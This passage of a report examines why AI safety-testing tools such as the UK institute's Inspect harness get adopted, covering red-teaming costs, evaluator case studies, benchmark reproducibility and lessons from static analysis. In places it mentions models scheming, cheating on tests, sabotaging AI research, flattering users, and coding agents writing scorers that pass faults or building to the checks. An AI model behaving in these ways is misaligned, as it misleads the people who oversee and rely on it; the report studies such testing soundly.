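Someone has to approve that bill and issue the access keys. The team also needs the model supplier's permission, because a burst of hostile prompts can look like an attack. Sinha and colleagues note that the usage policies of leading suppliers often don't protect people who test security in good faith. If the toolkit sends data to an outside service, the bank's privacy staff will want a say too.

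The toolkit handles most of the logging. Many tools record every prompt and reply, and many also produce summary figures. CSET points out that a full log quickly becomes too long to read, while a single figure hides the differences between failures. The 12 hours in the table would be enough to build a simple page where the supervisor can read the failed conversations without opening a terminal.

### Acting on the results

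*Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside organisations, divides the work into preparation, the exercise and follow-up. Testing toolkits mostly help with the exercise. In the bank's table, follow-up takes 130 hours, more than a third of the total.

The tests need a place in the bank's release process, so managers have to decide when they run, which results block a release and who may overrule a block. The team might propose that a single leak of account details blocks a release, while two wrong answers about opening hours do not. The toolkit can apply such a rule once somebody has written it, but only a manager can make colleagues follow it when they have promised customers a new feature by Friday.

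*Fixes.* A programmer can often repair an ordinary software fault with a small code change. Many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, according to Sinha and colleagues, who recommend designing systems that stay safe when the model fails. The bank cannot retrain its supplier's model in any case, but it can prevent the assistant from opening any account except the logged-in customer's, so a fraudster who tricks it gains nothing. That means changing the login software, which probably belongs to another department.

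Findings have to reach the right people. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI*, an article on using AI for cyber defence, lists this, checks on the model's output and human review as things a powerful model does not provide by itself. Teams should also share some findings outside their organisation. Sinha and colleagues describe a flaw that let people extract a model's training data. Researchers reported it to OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

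The team needs a report for the bank's risk committee, which will want to know whether the assistant is safe enough. The committee can't judge that from an attack success rate alone. If the assistant fails 6 of 100 tests, the rate is 6%. If the team adds 100 easy tests and the assistant passes them all, the rate falls to 3%, though the assistant is no safer. The committee also needs to know what the team tested, why it chose those tests and how often the scorer was wrong. CSET notes that AI red teaming has few established standards, so the team has to work out the report's format itself.

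A bank has one advantage in that its cybersecurity staff probably already agree on rules before they attack a system and have a routine for reporting what they find. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to adopt these habits, and argue more broadly that AI red teaming belongs within cybersecurity. Opponents reply that AI is different enough to need its own procedures. Whoever is right, Moore allowed for complements that the customer already owns, and a large bank owns more of them than a start-up does.

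### What the UK institute added to Inspect

AISI has published its own account of what a harness needs around it. It released Inspect in May 2024 and, AISI's blog shows, followed it with an *Engineering Playbook* on 18 June 2026. In the announcement, AISI described much of the supporting work as "invisible, rarely documented, and developed from scratch by every team" that attempts serious evaluation. The playbook divides the work into five layers:

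- Evaluate is the testing framework, which includes Inspect. It makes tests repeatable and lets users compare models from different suppliers.
- Isolate contains the system under test, with stricter containment for riskier work.
- Connect sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call. It lets the institute audit those calls and control their cost.
- Run gives researchers a machine to work on, with data, computing power and a way to turn their work into an application that others can use.
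- Scale provides supercomputers for running the largest models whose weights are public.

Only one of the five layers, Evaluate, describes the core product, so the other four are complements. AISI also offers Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and links to open-source code for the other layers where such code exists. Where it doesn't, users get a description and have to build that part themselves.

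The playbook would help the bank less than it helps another government institute. Isolate, Connect and Run mainly concern isolation, computing and credentials, which take 36 of the bank's 372 hours of extra work. The bank doesn't need a supercomputer, whereas AISI tests powerful agents on a large scale, so infrastructure is a much bigger part of its work. The bank's biggest tasks are test data, fixes and the scorer, which depend on what its assistant is for. The bank still has to do that work, though a general playbook can explain how to organise it.

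### What coding agents can supply

AI coding agents have made some of these complements much easier to provide. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can take the code behind a scientific paper, install what it needs and reproduce the results, which resembles the work of getting an unfamiliar toolkit to run. The benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, now describes it as solved, after Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Anthropic's Claude Code than in the benchmark's own agent software. The setup needed no human attention, but the researchers corrected some grading errors by hand before reaching that verdict.

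In the bank's case, a coding agent could install the toolkit, connect it to the assistant, set up the sandbox and build the page for reading logs. These tasks take 70 of the 380 hours. If the agent did them without using any of the team's time, the total would fall by 18%, to 310 hours. The agent could also draft test conversations and write code for fixes. If that halved the time for both, the total would fall further, to 235 hours, and checking the scorer would become the largest item.

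The evidence on whether agents can build a sound scorer is less encouraging. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services asked Claude Code to write evaluations for 20 AI agents, such as a trip planner and a hotel search assistant. They counted an evaluation as a success if it ran at the first attempt and gave meaningful results. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and told to plan before writing the code, Claude Code succeeded in 12 of 40 cases (30%). When the researchers added reusable code, written guidance on how to evaluate agents and a way to look up current documentation, the success rate rose to 65%, and each evaluation took about four minutes.

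Nine of the remaining 14 failures came from the same easily fixed mistake, a missing piece of code for the DeepEval library. The researchers estimate that correcting it would raise the success rate to 87.5%. Newer models may avoid the mistake.

A more serious problem is that an evaluation can run without errors but measure the wrong thing. Without the added guidance, the agents often planned a thoughtful assessment and then wrote code that counted keywords. One scorer rated travel plans by searching for 30 action verbs, so a remark that the museum was closed could score as well as a detailed plan for visiting it. A busy engineer might not notice this flaw in a neat report full of numbers.

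More recent models have a related weakness. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four coding agents wrote checks for ordinary software in 291 tasks. Each agent received a written requirement and a piece of code that was supposed to meet it. Its checks had to reject a version of the code that broke the requirement and accept other versions that met it. The best agent, using GLM-5.3, did both in 63% of tasks, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 50% for Claude Opus 5. The four agents' average costs ranged from $0.43 to $1.79 per task.

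The agents tended to treat the code in front of them as correct. On 100 sampled tasks, Zhong and colleagues gave them a faulty version of the code as the example without telling them it was faulty. All four did much worse, and Claude Opus 5 fell from 52% to 21%. The instructions told them to follow the written requirement, but their checks often accepted the fault or rejected correct code.

The researchers made the tasks hard by keeping only faults that the software's existing tests had missed, and none of the tasks involved judging a conversation. But the bank could easily run into the same problem. Suppose its assistant wrongly tells customers that they can reclaim a fee. A coding agent that studies the assistant to write a scorer may take the refund policy from the assistant's own answers, and the scorer will then pass the error it should catch. An agent that works from the bank's published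 terms has a better chance of catching the error, but a person still has to make sure that the agent uses those terms.

Agents also tend not to decide for themselves what needs checking. *Building to the Test* (2026), a small study of two coding agents, found that they put satisfying the checks they were given ahead of building the product they had been asked for. The paper argues that a competent engineer picks the right way to validate her work without being told, which the agents did not do. An agent could list twenty possible threats to a bank's AI assistant in a minute, but the bank would still have to decide which ones it can accept.

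### Does cheap software weaken Moore's rule?

Some investors think coding agents have changed the economics of software altogether. Siew (2026), in *Software is dead. Long live software*, argues that AI has turned engineering into a commodity and left taste and trust as the scarce assets. Applied to Moore's model, her argument suggests that sellers no longer need to finish the product, because customers can have an agent fill the gaps. A pragmatist who once rejected a tool over four days of integration work might now have an agent finish that work in a morning, or even write the whole testing tool instead of downloading one.

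This is largely right for integration, and it removes one of the oldest explanations for why good tools go unused. Moore once used AI as an example of a technology that had stalled. *Bodies in the Chasm*, a lecture slide hosted by Stanford, quotes his reasons from *Crossing the Chasm*: AI was hard to integrate with existing systems, it had no established design methods, and too few people knew how to implement it. Coding agents help a great deal with the first problem, but the lack of standards and the unchecked scorers suggest that AI testing still has the other two.

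Dillen worries about a glut of similar products, but he maintains in Ivey Business Journal that Moore's framework "isn't obsolete". He advises sellers to target a very specific user and an event that forces that user to act, such as a change in compliance rules. A toolkit for testing banks' assistants against banks' rules would follow that advice and supply some of the test data that the five-person team now has to write. An agent that wrote a private tool for every bank would save banks from having to search for one, but would leave each with code that only its own staff maintain.

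Coding agents also need complements. When Zhou and colleagues removed their system's access to current documentation, its success rate with Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 65% to 20%, mostly because the agent wrote code for outdated versions of the software. Documentation therefore remains part of the whole product even if only agents read it.

Human judgement is harder to replace. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), a study of how companies use AI agents in software development, found that human evaluation was still the check they trusted, but also a bottleneck. Automated tools caught errors in the code but could not establish that it did what regulations intended. Faster coding worsens the bottleneck because the bank can now change its assistant every day, and each change may need another round of tests. The risk committee will want a named person to vouch for the results, and that person will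 need time to read some of the conversations.

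## Why did specialist evaluators adopt Inspect?

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free evaluation harness, is the best-documented example of a safety-testing tool that organisations have adopted. Two specialist evaluators, Apollo Research and METR, switched to it from harnesses they had built themselves. Apollo published its reasons, and good support from Inspect's developers was among the most important. Moore's model would predict the importance of support, though both organisations were running evaluations long before they switched.

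### What Inspect does

The AI Safety Institute (AISI), as it was then called, released Inspect's code on 10 May 2024. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) listed start-ups, academics, AI developers and other governments as intended users. JJ Allaire, who led the work, told OpenUK, which promotes open technology, that AISI chose an open licence to build trust and encourage others to take part.

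A test in Inspect is called a task. Each question in its dataset has a correct answer or guidance for the scorer. The solver obtains the model's answer, either with a single request or by letting an agent work through many steps.

UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation includes a computer security task written in about twenty lines of code. One question is how to store the passwords for a login system, and the expected answer is to hash them with a strong algorithm. A model could phrase that in many ways, so an AI model scores the answers. Unless the user names another grader, the model being tested grades itself, which a newcomer could easily overlook.

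Inspect logs each run, and users can read individual conversations in a browser-based viewer. Inspect works with more than 20 model suppliers, so a team can run the same task on another supplier's model by changing one setting.

### Apollo's three-month trial

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, or secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Before adopting Inspect, it had spent about a year on its own harness and run tens of thousands of test samples with it. On 13 November 2024, it announced in *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* that after a three-month trial it would build all its new evaluations in Inspect.

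Apollo had several reasons to stay with its own software. Moving its existing evaluations to Inspect might take weeks and would introduce new bugs. A general-purpose tool could also be more complicated than one built for a single team. Apollo would lose control over the design, and it already disagreed with Inspect's lower emphasis on type safety, a way of catching programming errors before the code runs. It also worried that outside maintainers would be slow to add the features it needed.

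Some of Apollo's reasons for switching concerned the core product. Inspect could handle the evaluations Apollo already ran, although Apollo found various problems during the trial that it thought could be fixed. Inspect also had features that Apollo's harness lacked, such as web browsing for agents and a way to approve an agent's actions before it takes them.

Another reason was support, a complement to the software itself. Apollo often received good answers to complex questions within minutes or hours, and the developers added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them. Apollo also expected the team to maintain Inspect for at least a few years. That has held for two years so far, and UK AISI was still publishing fixes in October 2026.

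The remaining reasons were network effects, which are benefits that grow as more people use a product. Apollo had found it painful to convert its evaluations into each partner's preferred format, and it hoped that everyone would settle on Inspect's. A shared format would also let teams compare code and avoid solving the same problems separately.

Moore's model explains network effects less well. His pragmatists care about other customers because they want evidence that a product works. Apollo also wanted other evaluators to use Inspect because those who did were easier to work with, even if Apollo never asked for their opinion of it.

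Support from Inspect's developers seems to have decided Apollo's choice. Apollo wrote that it began the trial sceptical, because of the work of migrating and the loss of control, and that the trial convinced it the developers were competent and would take its needs seriously. Moore expects these concerns from pragmatists, but Apollo had them even though it had an enthusiast's skills and could maintain its own harness.

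Apollo had reasons to praise Inspect generously in public, since it wanted to keep working with Inspect's developers and hoped that others would adopt the tool. A small team can answer Apollo within the hour only while it has few such users, and could hardly do the same for thousands of application developers.

AISI later attributed Apollo's switch to features that would have taken Apollo months to build, specifically secure sandboxes for agents and tools for examining a model's internal workings. In its own announcement, Apollo described these as examples of features it expected Inspect to add. Apollo therefore adopted Inspect partly for features it expected later, as visionaries do in Moore's model.

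### METR moves from Vivaria to Inspect

METR built its own system, Vivaria, in 2023. Vivaria ran AI agents on test tasks, stored the results in a database and let researchers read and comment on each step in a web browser. METR now says on its *Vivaria* site that it is moving its own work to Inspect and winding down development of new Vivaria features, and it recommends Inspect for new projects.

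METR has published less than Apollo about why it switched to Inspect, but more about what switching involved. It is known for measuring a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. A new harness could change the same model's results, so METR (2026) ran five models on its old tasks in both its old harness and Inspect.

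| Model | Time horizon in Vivaria (minutes) | Time horizon in Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

All the Inspect estimates fell within Vivaria's margins of error, which were wide. But GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria when METR compared them task by task, probably because Vivaria's prompts and surrounding software suited those models slightly better. METR then ran three models on a larger set of tasks in both systems and found only minor differences. For o3, the time horizon was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect.

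These checks make switching extra work that a newcomer would not have. An organisation that publishes results over several years has to show that a change in those results comes from the models and not from its own evaluation software.

METR also had to replace the parts of Vivaria that Inspect did not cover, so it built Hawk, a platform for running large numbers of Inspect evaluations on cloud computers. A researcher writes a short file listing the tasks, agents and models to test. Hawk then starts an isolated environment for each job, manages the access keys for the models, streams the logs, and puts the results in a database that staff can browse. The bank in the previous section needed several of the same features.

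So METR stopped maintaining a core product and continued to build complements. This is a sensible division of labour, because many organisations can share a way to define and score a test, while each has its own cloud accounts and security rules. METR has published one of these complements, Hawk, for anyone to use, and Hawk's latest release dates from October 2026. But Hawk needs complements too, because a team that downloads it still has to set up a cloud deployment.

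Like Moore's enthusiasts, METR filled the gaps itself. A member of its technical staff, whom AISI quotes, called Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations.

### Who else builds on Inspect

According to AISI, more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect's code by June 2026. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* put the number at just over 50 in November 2024. This growth shows an active community, but the figures count individual contributors and don't measure how many organisations run Inspect regularly.

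AISI also reports that other government institutions have adopted Inspect. One of them, the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), confirms this in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), which calls Inspect the framework CAISI uses to run evaluations. Models sometimes pass a test by a route its designers did not intend, and CAISI had too many transcripts for people to check them all. Like METR, CAISI had the staff to build what was missing. Its addition to Inspect had several AI reviewers read each transcript, look for known kinds of cheating, and rate their confidence from 1 to 10.

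Among frontier developers, the clearest link to Inspect is Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. One AI model plays a user and tries to draw out bad behaviour, such as deception or flattery, from the model being tested. Another model then scores the conversation. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

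According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documentation, Petri is built on Inspect, and users start it with Inspect commands. People who already know Inspect can therefore learn Petri quickly, and using Petri teaches newcomers some of Inspect. Petri includes more than 170 opening scenarios and 38 scales for judging behaviour, which saves users some of the work of writing test data and a scorer.

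Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that Allaire founded and that now develops Inspect jointly with AISI. Anthropic wanted outsiders to see Petri's results as neutral. Perceived neutrality is a complement too, because a company that tests its model with a competitor's tool may struggle to convince itself or others that the test was fair.

Other frontier developers have been involved, but the evidence is vaguer. Allaire's announcement listed "frontier labs" among the contributors but didn't name them. An engineer at such a company may contribute a fix even if the company doesn't use Inspect to decide whether to release a model.

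### Who pays for the ready-made tests

Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests, is probably Inspect's most valuable complement for a newcomer. It began in May 2024 as a set of examples, and AISI launched it as a separate project that November with the British organisation Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. Before then, researchers often had to spend a long time getting a published agent benchmark's code to work, but with Inspect Evals they could run one with a single command.

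AISI's figure of more than 200 evaluations probably refers to tasks. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* lists more than 120 evaluations and more than 200 tasks, because one evaluation can contain several tasks.

Each new test still needs work after it is published. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the maintainers at Arcadia Impact checked new tests. They ran a leading model on part of each test and expected a score within 5% of the original result. Larger gaps were fairly common, because researchers often don't report details such as the exact model settings. Contributors usually limited a check to $100 or to 10–20% of the questions, which could miss rare problems. After an update, someone had to repeat the manual checks.

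Volunteers did much of the conversion in groups of five to ten engineers. Each group ran for five weeks under a project manager. AISI paid for development and maintenance, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating the volunteers. Separately, an engineer supported by donors on the funding site Manifund planned to work on Inspect and related projects for two months, but stayed for seven and made 56 contributions.

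In autumn 2025, AISI's funding for this arrangement fell short of what Arcadia Impact had requested. Arcadia had asked AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from one and a half. The £53,000 contract for September to November covered only 1.2, because AISI's budget was tight and a new tax requirement took part of the money. Arcadia estimated that it would have about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer most bug reports and proposed changes within its three-day target.

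Arcadia asked for $50,000 on Manifund to cover the gap while it looked for more funders. That would bring its budget for the three months to £90,000, or about £360,000 a year at the same rate. Frontier developers spend far more, but this is a lot for a project with no customers to charge.

The appeal also described complaints from eight staff at AISI and CAISI who had sent detailed feedback. Some did not trust the tests enough to use them without rechecking the code, which was work the collection was meant to save them. Other tests crashed, or behaved differently without warning after outside software changed. Arcadia had a reason to stress these problems, since it was asking for money to fix them. But the complaints came from people who used the tests in their work, and they show that even Inspect's closest users did not have a whole product.

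Donors provided the full amount. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, contributed $10,000 from money he distributes through Manifund, and Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the last $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn suggested the work deserved hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. Apollo had adopted Inspect, so Hobbhahn was helping to fund complements to a tool his own organisation used, though as a donor rather than a customer.

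On 8 May 2026, the maintainers of Inspect Evals reduced their workload by no longer accepting code for new tests. Contributors now keep the code in their own repositories, and the maintainers list it in a register. The maintainers said that tests sharing one package could break each other when their software requirements conflicted, and that thorough checks on every submission discouraged contributors. Sharing a test is now easier, but users have less help judging its quality.

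Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* still welcomed fixes to existing tests after that change. By 23 November 2026, only contributors with prior approval could submit them, according to Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* (2026). Everyone else can report a problem and upload logs that show it. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that had taken over maintenance by then, did not explain the restriction. The work of reviewing code written by AI agents may have been one reason, since the earlier guide already required a person to review and test such code before submitting it.

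A seller can use its income to pay for more support as it gains customers. Inspect Evals had more users to help each year, but its income depended on one government contract and a few donors, so its maintainers passed some of the work back to contributors and users.

### How well the case fits Moore's model

Apollo's decision supports Moore's claim that customers want more than the core product. Specialist evaluators also nearly fit his definition of a market, because they share needs, work with one another and notice what the others use. In its announcement, Apollo invited undecided organisations to get in touch, which made it the kind of reference pragmatists look for.

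Moore's model fits less well on whether a product has to be complete. Apollo adopted Inspect with known problems, METR built Hawk, and government staff rechecked tests they did not trust. For organisations with enough engineers, missing complements made Inspect harder to adopt but did not rule it out. Some evaluators may also have tried Inspect and given up because something was missing, but they would have had little reason to announce it.

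Adopting Inspect also made it easier to work with AISI, a government body that tests the most advanced models. Apollo noted that it and AISI had similar needs, and it expected both to benefit. A start-up that offered an equally good harness and equally fast support, but no such collaboration, might have had less success.

Above all, Apollo and METR already wanted to run evaluations. Each expected enough benefit from them to build its own harness, and Inspect let them do the same work with fewer resources. Because both were replacing an existing harness, their switch to Inspect did not increase the number of organisations that test AI systems. Their experience therefore cannot show whether better complements would persuade a developer with little interest in testing.

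## Does better integration and documentation raise use?

Developers are far more likely to act on a tool's warnings if they see them during their normal work. Facebook and Google both found this with tools that check ordinary code for bugs, and their experience is the best evidence that complements matter. The evidence from AI is weaker. Safety benchmarks with working code get more citations, and developers who tried early AI fairness tools had trouble with them, but neither finding shows that better complements would attract more users.

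### Safety benchmarks that run

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of complements on AI testing tools. The team collected every safety benchmark they could find, 31 in total, from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to November 2024 on three topics: prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and hallucination (a model making things up). One junior and one senior doctoral researcher separately followed each benchmark's instructions and tried to run its code, stopping after four hours if it still didn't work. The team recorded the better of the two results. The work took more than 220 hours.

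| Result | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code ran as published | 12 | 39% |
| Code ran after the researchers fixed it | 9 | 29% |
| Code did not run | 3 | 10% |
| Data but no code | 3 | 10% |
| Nothing public | 4 | 13% |

Only five benchmarks (16%) had a flawless installation guide. The common faults were small, such as a missing version number for software the code relied on, or a file path that didn't exist on the user's computer. Chu and colleagues write that 61% of the benchmarks need changes before they run, but that figure includes the seven that published no code. Half of the 24 that published code ran without changes.

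Small faults can affect results as well as waste time. When OpenAI released version 1.0 of its software library, old commands stopped working, which caused problems in six benchmarks. One researcher rewrote the commands, and another patched the library. Both repairs worked, but teams that repair a benchmark differently may no longer be running the same test.

People who knew the field and had a powerful server took about two hours on average to get a benchmark running. The imaginary bank in an earlier section faced 372 hours of work beyond installing its toolkit, and a benchmark that installed perfectly would save it very little of that work.

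Chu and colleagues measured adoption by counting the citations each benchmark's paper received per day, excluding self-citations. Papers with code that ran had significantly more citations per day than papers with no accessible code (p = 0.004, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about four times in a thousand). Papers whose code ran without changes also had significantly more than those with no accessible code, but papers whose code needed repairs did not.

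The study found no significant difference between code that ran as published and code that needed repairs, so it does not show that researchers reward code that works straight away. It offers better support for publishing working code than for perfecting it. However, the comparison had 12 benchmarks in one group and nine in the other, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

A paper's citation rate also correlated, at 0.71, with the standing of its most prominent author, measured by how many well-cited papers that person had written. Scores from Pylint, a program that checks whether code follows good style, were unrelated to citations. Moore would expect this, since customers care about the result and seldom inspect how the seller built the product.

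Citations are a poor measure of how many people use a benchmark. They can include researchers who list it as related work without running it, and miss users such as an engineer at a bank who runs it before every release. Chu and colleagues chose citations because nobody keeps a record of which benchmarks people run.

Chu and colleagues make no causal claim, and even a real link between working code and use might not mean that the code brought the users. Users of a popular benchmark report its faults, which gives its authors a reason to fix them, and the two researchers saw each benchmark only as it was when they tested it. A well-funded team may also produce both a better benchmark and better code.

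### Why fairness toolkits were hard to use

Some of these problems are older than chatbots. In the late 2010s, companies began to release fairness toolkits. These toolkits measure whether a model treats groups of people differently, for example by approving fewer loans for women, and include methods for reducing the difference. IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn are the best known.

Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) argued in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* that there were already too many tools for responsible AI, citing a review that counted 106 tools and methods. Few came with practical guidance. A paper or code repository might explain what a tool did, but not how to adapt it to a particular company or what to do when it failed. Schiff and colleagues thought most people would be able to use only well-documented tools, which would probably come from rich companies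 or universities.

Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 met that standard, but people still struggled with them. In 2021, Lee and Singh compared six fairness toolkits using interviews and a survey, and found gaps between what the toolkits could do and what practitioners needed. They rated Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 among the most useful and best documented. For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues watched 11 practitioners use these two toolkits for the first time.

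Each participant built a model to predict which pupils at Portuguese secondary schools needed extra tutoring. In an hour-long interview, they explored both toolkits for half an hour, then chose one and tried to use it to check their model for unfairness while thinking aloud. They wanted three complements to a toolkit: a way to learn it quickly, because they had little time at work; a connection to the software they already used for building models; and help explaining the results to colleagues without technical training.

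Some participants misused the toolkits. AI Fairness 360 offers more than 70 ways to measure bias, and IBM advises using it only for a narrow set of problems, so a newcomer in a hurry can pick a measure that does not fit. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025), a review of the field, lists beginners' difficulties among the main findings of the study by Deng and colleagues. But Deng and colleagues attribute the misuse largely to how little time companies allow for fairness work. A clearer manual saves some time, but only the company can allow more of it for this work.

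The study is good evidence of which complements were missing, but poor evidence of how much their absence reduced use. Deng and colleagues recruited only people who had already encountered fairness problems at work, and 11 of the 23 they contacted after screening finished the study. These participants already had something like Moore's compelling reason to buy, so missing complements were the obstacle they were most likely to report.

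The toolkits have since become more varied, but many have not lasted. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025) examined 61 fairness tools on GitHub and found that 53% became inactive within three years. Projects connected to companies or other organisations outside universities were the most active and best maintained. A few newer tools serve a single field, such as health care, which fits Moore's advice to complete the product for one group of customers.

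Poor maintenance probably keeps some users away, because an abandoned tool is hard to rely on. A lack of users may also lead maintainers to give up. GitHub activity data can't distinguish between these two effects, and no experiment has given some companies a well-supported fairness toolkit and others only the code.

### The same warnings in a different place

Stronger evidence comes from static analysis, in which a program looks for faults in code without running it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes how the company introduced Infer, a tool that finds places where an app could crash because a value is missing. At first, Infer checked all the code for Facebook's Android app every night. The Infer team read the results and assigned 20 to 30 of the faults to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, though the team believed fewer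 than 20% of the warnings were false alarms.

The team then set Infer to check each code change when a developer submitted it for a colleague to review before it went into the product. Infer's warnings appeared as comments alongside the colleague's. Developers now fixed more than 70% of the faults, although the analysis and the rate of false alarms were the same as before.

Developers told the Infer team that the nightly list had failed because dealing with an item on it meant stopping their work to remember how other code worked. Often that code had little to do with what they were working on, and the person who wrote it might have left the company. During a review, developers were already thinking about the code in question and expected to make corrections.

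Chance is unlikely to explain the jump from near zero to 70%, even with so few faults on the first list. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and the faults changed along with where developers saw them. The nightly list covered old code, while the review comments covered only faults that the new change would introduce. Testing and use have probably already exposed the worst faults in old code.

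*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) reports a survey of developers who had received warnings. They considered 74% of the faults flagged while they were building their code to be real problems, compared with 21% of those in code already in Google's codebase. So some of Infer's success in code review probably came from showing developers faults that were more worth fixing.

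Google also had its own failures, with a free tool called FindBugs:

- In 2006 it ran FindBugs every night and put the results on a dashboard. Few developers visited it.
- In 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week going through the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and fixed 640, or 16%. Many of the rest were real faults that weren't important enough to fix.
- Google then put FindBugs' warnings into code review, as Facebook later did with Infer. Developers lost confidence in the tool because too many warnings seemed wrong or pointless, and because individual settings meant that colleagues saw different results. Google dropped the arrangement in 2011.

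Showing warnings at the right moment was therefore not enough. Google's next system, Tricorder, also posted warnings in code review, but under stricter rules. Each check had to be easy to understand, include guidance on fixing the fault, and be useful to developers at least 90% of the time. Developers could click a button to reject a warning, and if they rejected more than 10% of a check's warnings, the Tricorder team switched it off until its author improved it. By January 2018, reviewers were asking for fixes more than 5,000 times a day and rejecting warnings about 250 times a day.

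One small example from Google involves only documentation. About once a week, someone complained that a particular check was wrong. The check was right every time, but developers misunderstood what the code it examined could accept. The team explained this in the warning, and the complaints stopped.

Google's 10% limit would be hard for many AI safety tests to meet. In the bank example, almost three-quarters of the answers the scorer flagged were false alarms. If the bank showed those results during code review, its engineers would probably learn to ignore them, as Google's did with FindBugs. So the bank should check its scorer before showing everyone the results.

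Slow testing is another obstacle. Infer's developers aimed to finish each check in 15 to 20 minutes and thought an hour might be too late to be useful. The bank needed 8,850 test runs to catch occasional faults reliably. At ten seconds each, the runs would take about a day in sequence, or 15 minutes if the bank could run 100 at once. A cheaper solution would be to run a few important tests on every change and the full set only before each release.

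A list of faults can work for people whose job is to deal with them. Facebook's security engineers used another tool, Zoncolan, partly through a searchable list of its findings, and Facebook reports that people acted on more than 80% of all Zoncolan's reports. This may be why specialist evaluators can work with a harness that produces only logs, while application developers need the important results sent to them.

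Neither company's experience shows how to persuade an organisation to adopt a tool, because someone at each company had already made that decision. Facebook switched Infer on for its developers. Google's managers typically did not require static analysis, but the company turned its checks on by default. Good integration then meant that thousands of developers did not have to decide for themselves.

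### Seeing colleagues use a tool

In *Quantifying Developers’ Adoption of Security Tools*, Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues (2015) applied Rogers's attributes to tools that find security flaws, which they describe as a preventive innovation. They surveyed people at 14 software companies and on five mailing lists for users of security tools. Agreement with 39 statements predicted whether someone used such tools. The table lists some of these statements.

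| Statement, paraphrased | What it measures | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| I have seen what others do with security tools | Visible results | 4.46 |
| My superiors expect me to use them | Management's expectations | 4.37 |
| They are cost-effective | Relative advantage | 3.95 |
| I know how to try them out | Trialability | 3.18 |
| My organisation often holds training on them | A complement | 2.65 |
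| They present their findings clearly | Complexity | 1.96 |
| Security is very important for my software | Concern about security | 1.49 |

An odds ratio of 4.46 means that each one-point increase in agreement on a five-point scale multiplies the odds of using security tools by 4.46. If 20% of those who were neutral about a statement used the tools, the model would predict 53% among those who agreed. For the statement about clear presentation, the same step would raise the share from 20% to 33%.

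Training and clear results therefore seem to help, but less than seeing colleagues use the tools or having a boss who expects their use. When Witschey and colleagues put all the statements into one model, seeing others use the tools was still the strongest predictor. General training on software security still had a smaller effect. Ease of trial was no longer significant, and clear presentation dropped out of the model.

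The sampling method makes these figures less reliable. In the companies, 130 of 194 respondents never used security tools, so the researchers looked for users on the mailing lists and added 61 people, 59 of whom used the tools. Anything common among people on those lists could look like a cause of adoption. People who use a tool are also more likely to notice others using it.

The survey is least helpful on integration. People whose organisations automatically ran security tools on their code were more likely to count as users (odds ratio 2.97). But the survey defined a user partly as someone whose code such tools checked automatically, so some of this association follows from the definition.

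Usage logs avoid some of these problems. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed Microsoft engineers who could all use Copilot CLI, an AI coding agent, from January to April 2026. When more than a quarter of an engineer's colleagues under the same manager's manager had used it in the previous two weeks, the engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high as when none had.

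The logs also show that engineers who had used an earlier version of Copilot inside their code editor were more likely to try the new agent, but less likely to use it on at least five of the next 14 days. An easier start might therefore attract many people who soon stop using the tool. The comparison with colleagues is only a correlation, since people in the same part of a company often do similar work. The findings also may not apply to safety tests, which can take months to show any benefit, while a coding agent helps its user at once.

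Google has come closest to testing the effect of a short written guide. Its developers write a one-page newsletter that hangs in the toilets, and some issues explain a software tool. In *Do Developers Discover New Tools On The Toilet?*, Murphy-Hill, Smith and colleagues (2019) took 12 such tools and forecast how many people would have used each without the newsletter, based on its earlier use and trends in more than 10,000 other tools. Over the next three weeks, use was generally higher than forecast. The researchers did not expect a newsletter alone to produce lasting adoption, and for some tools the increase later faded.

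### Does more use make AI systems safer?

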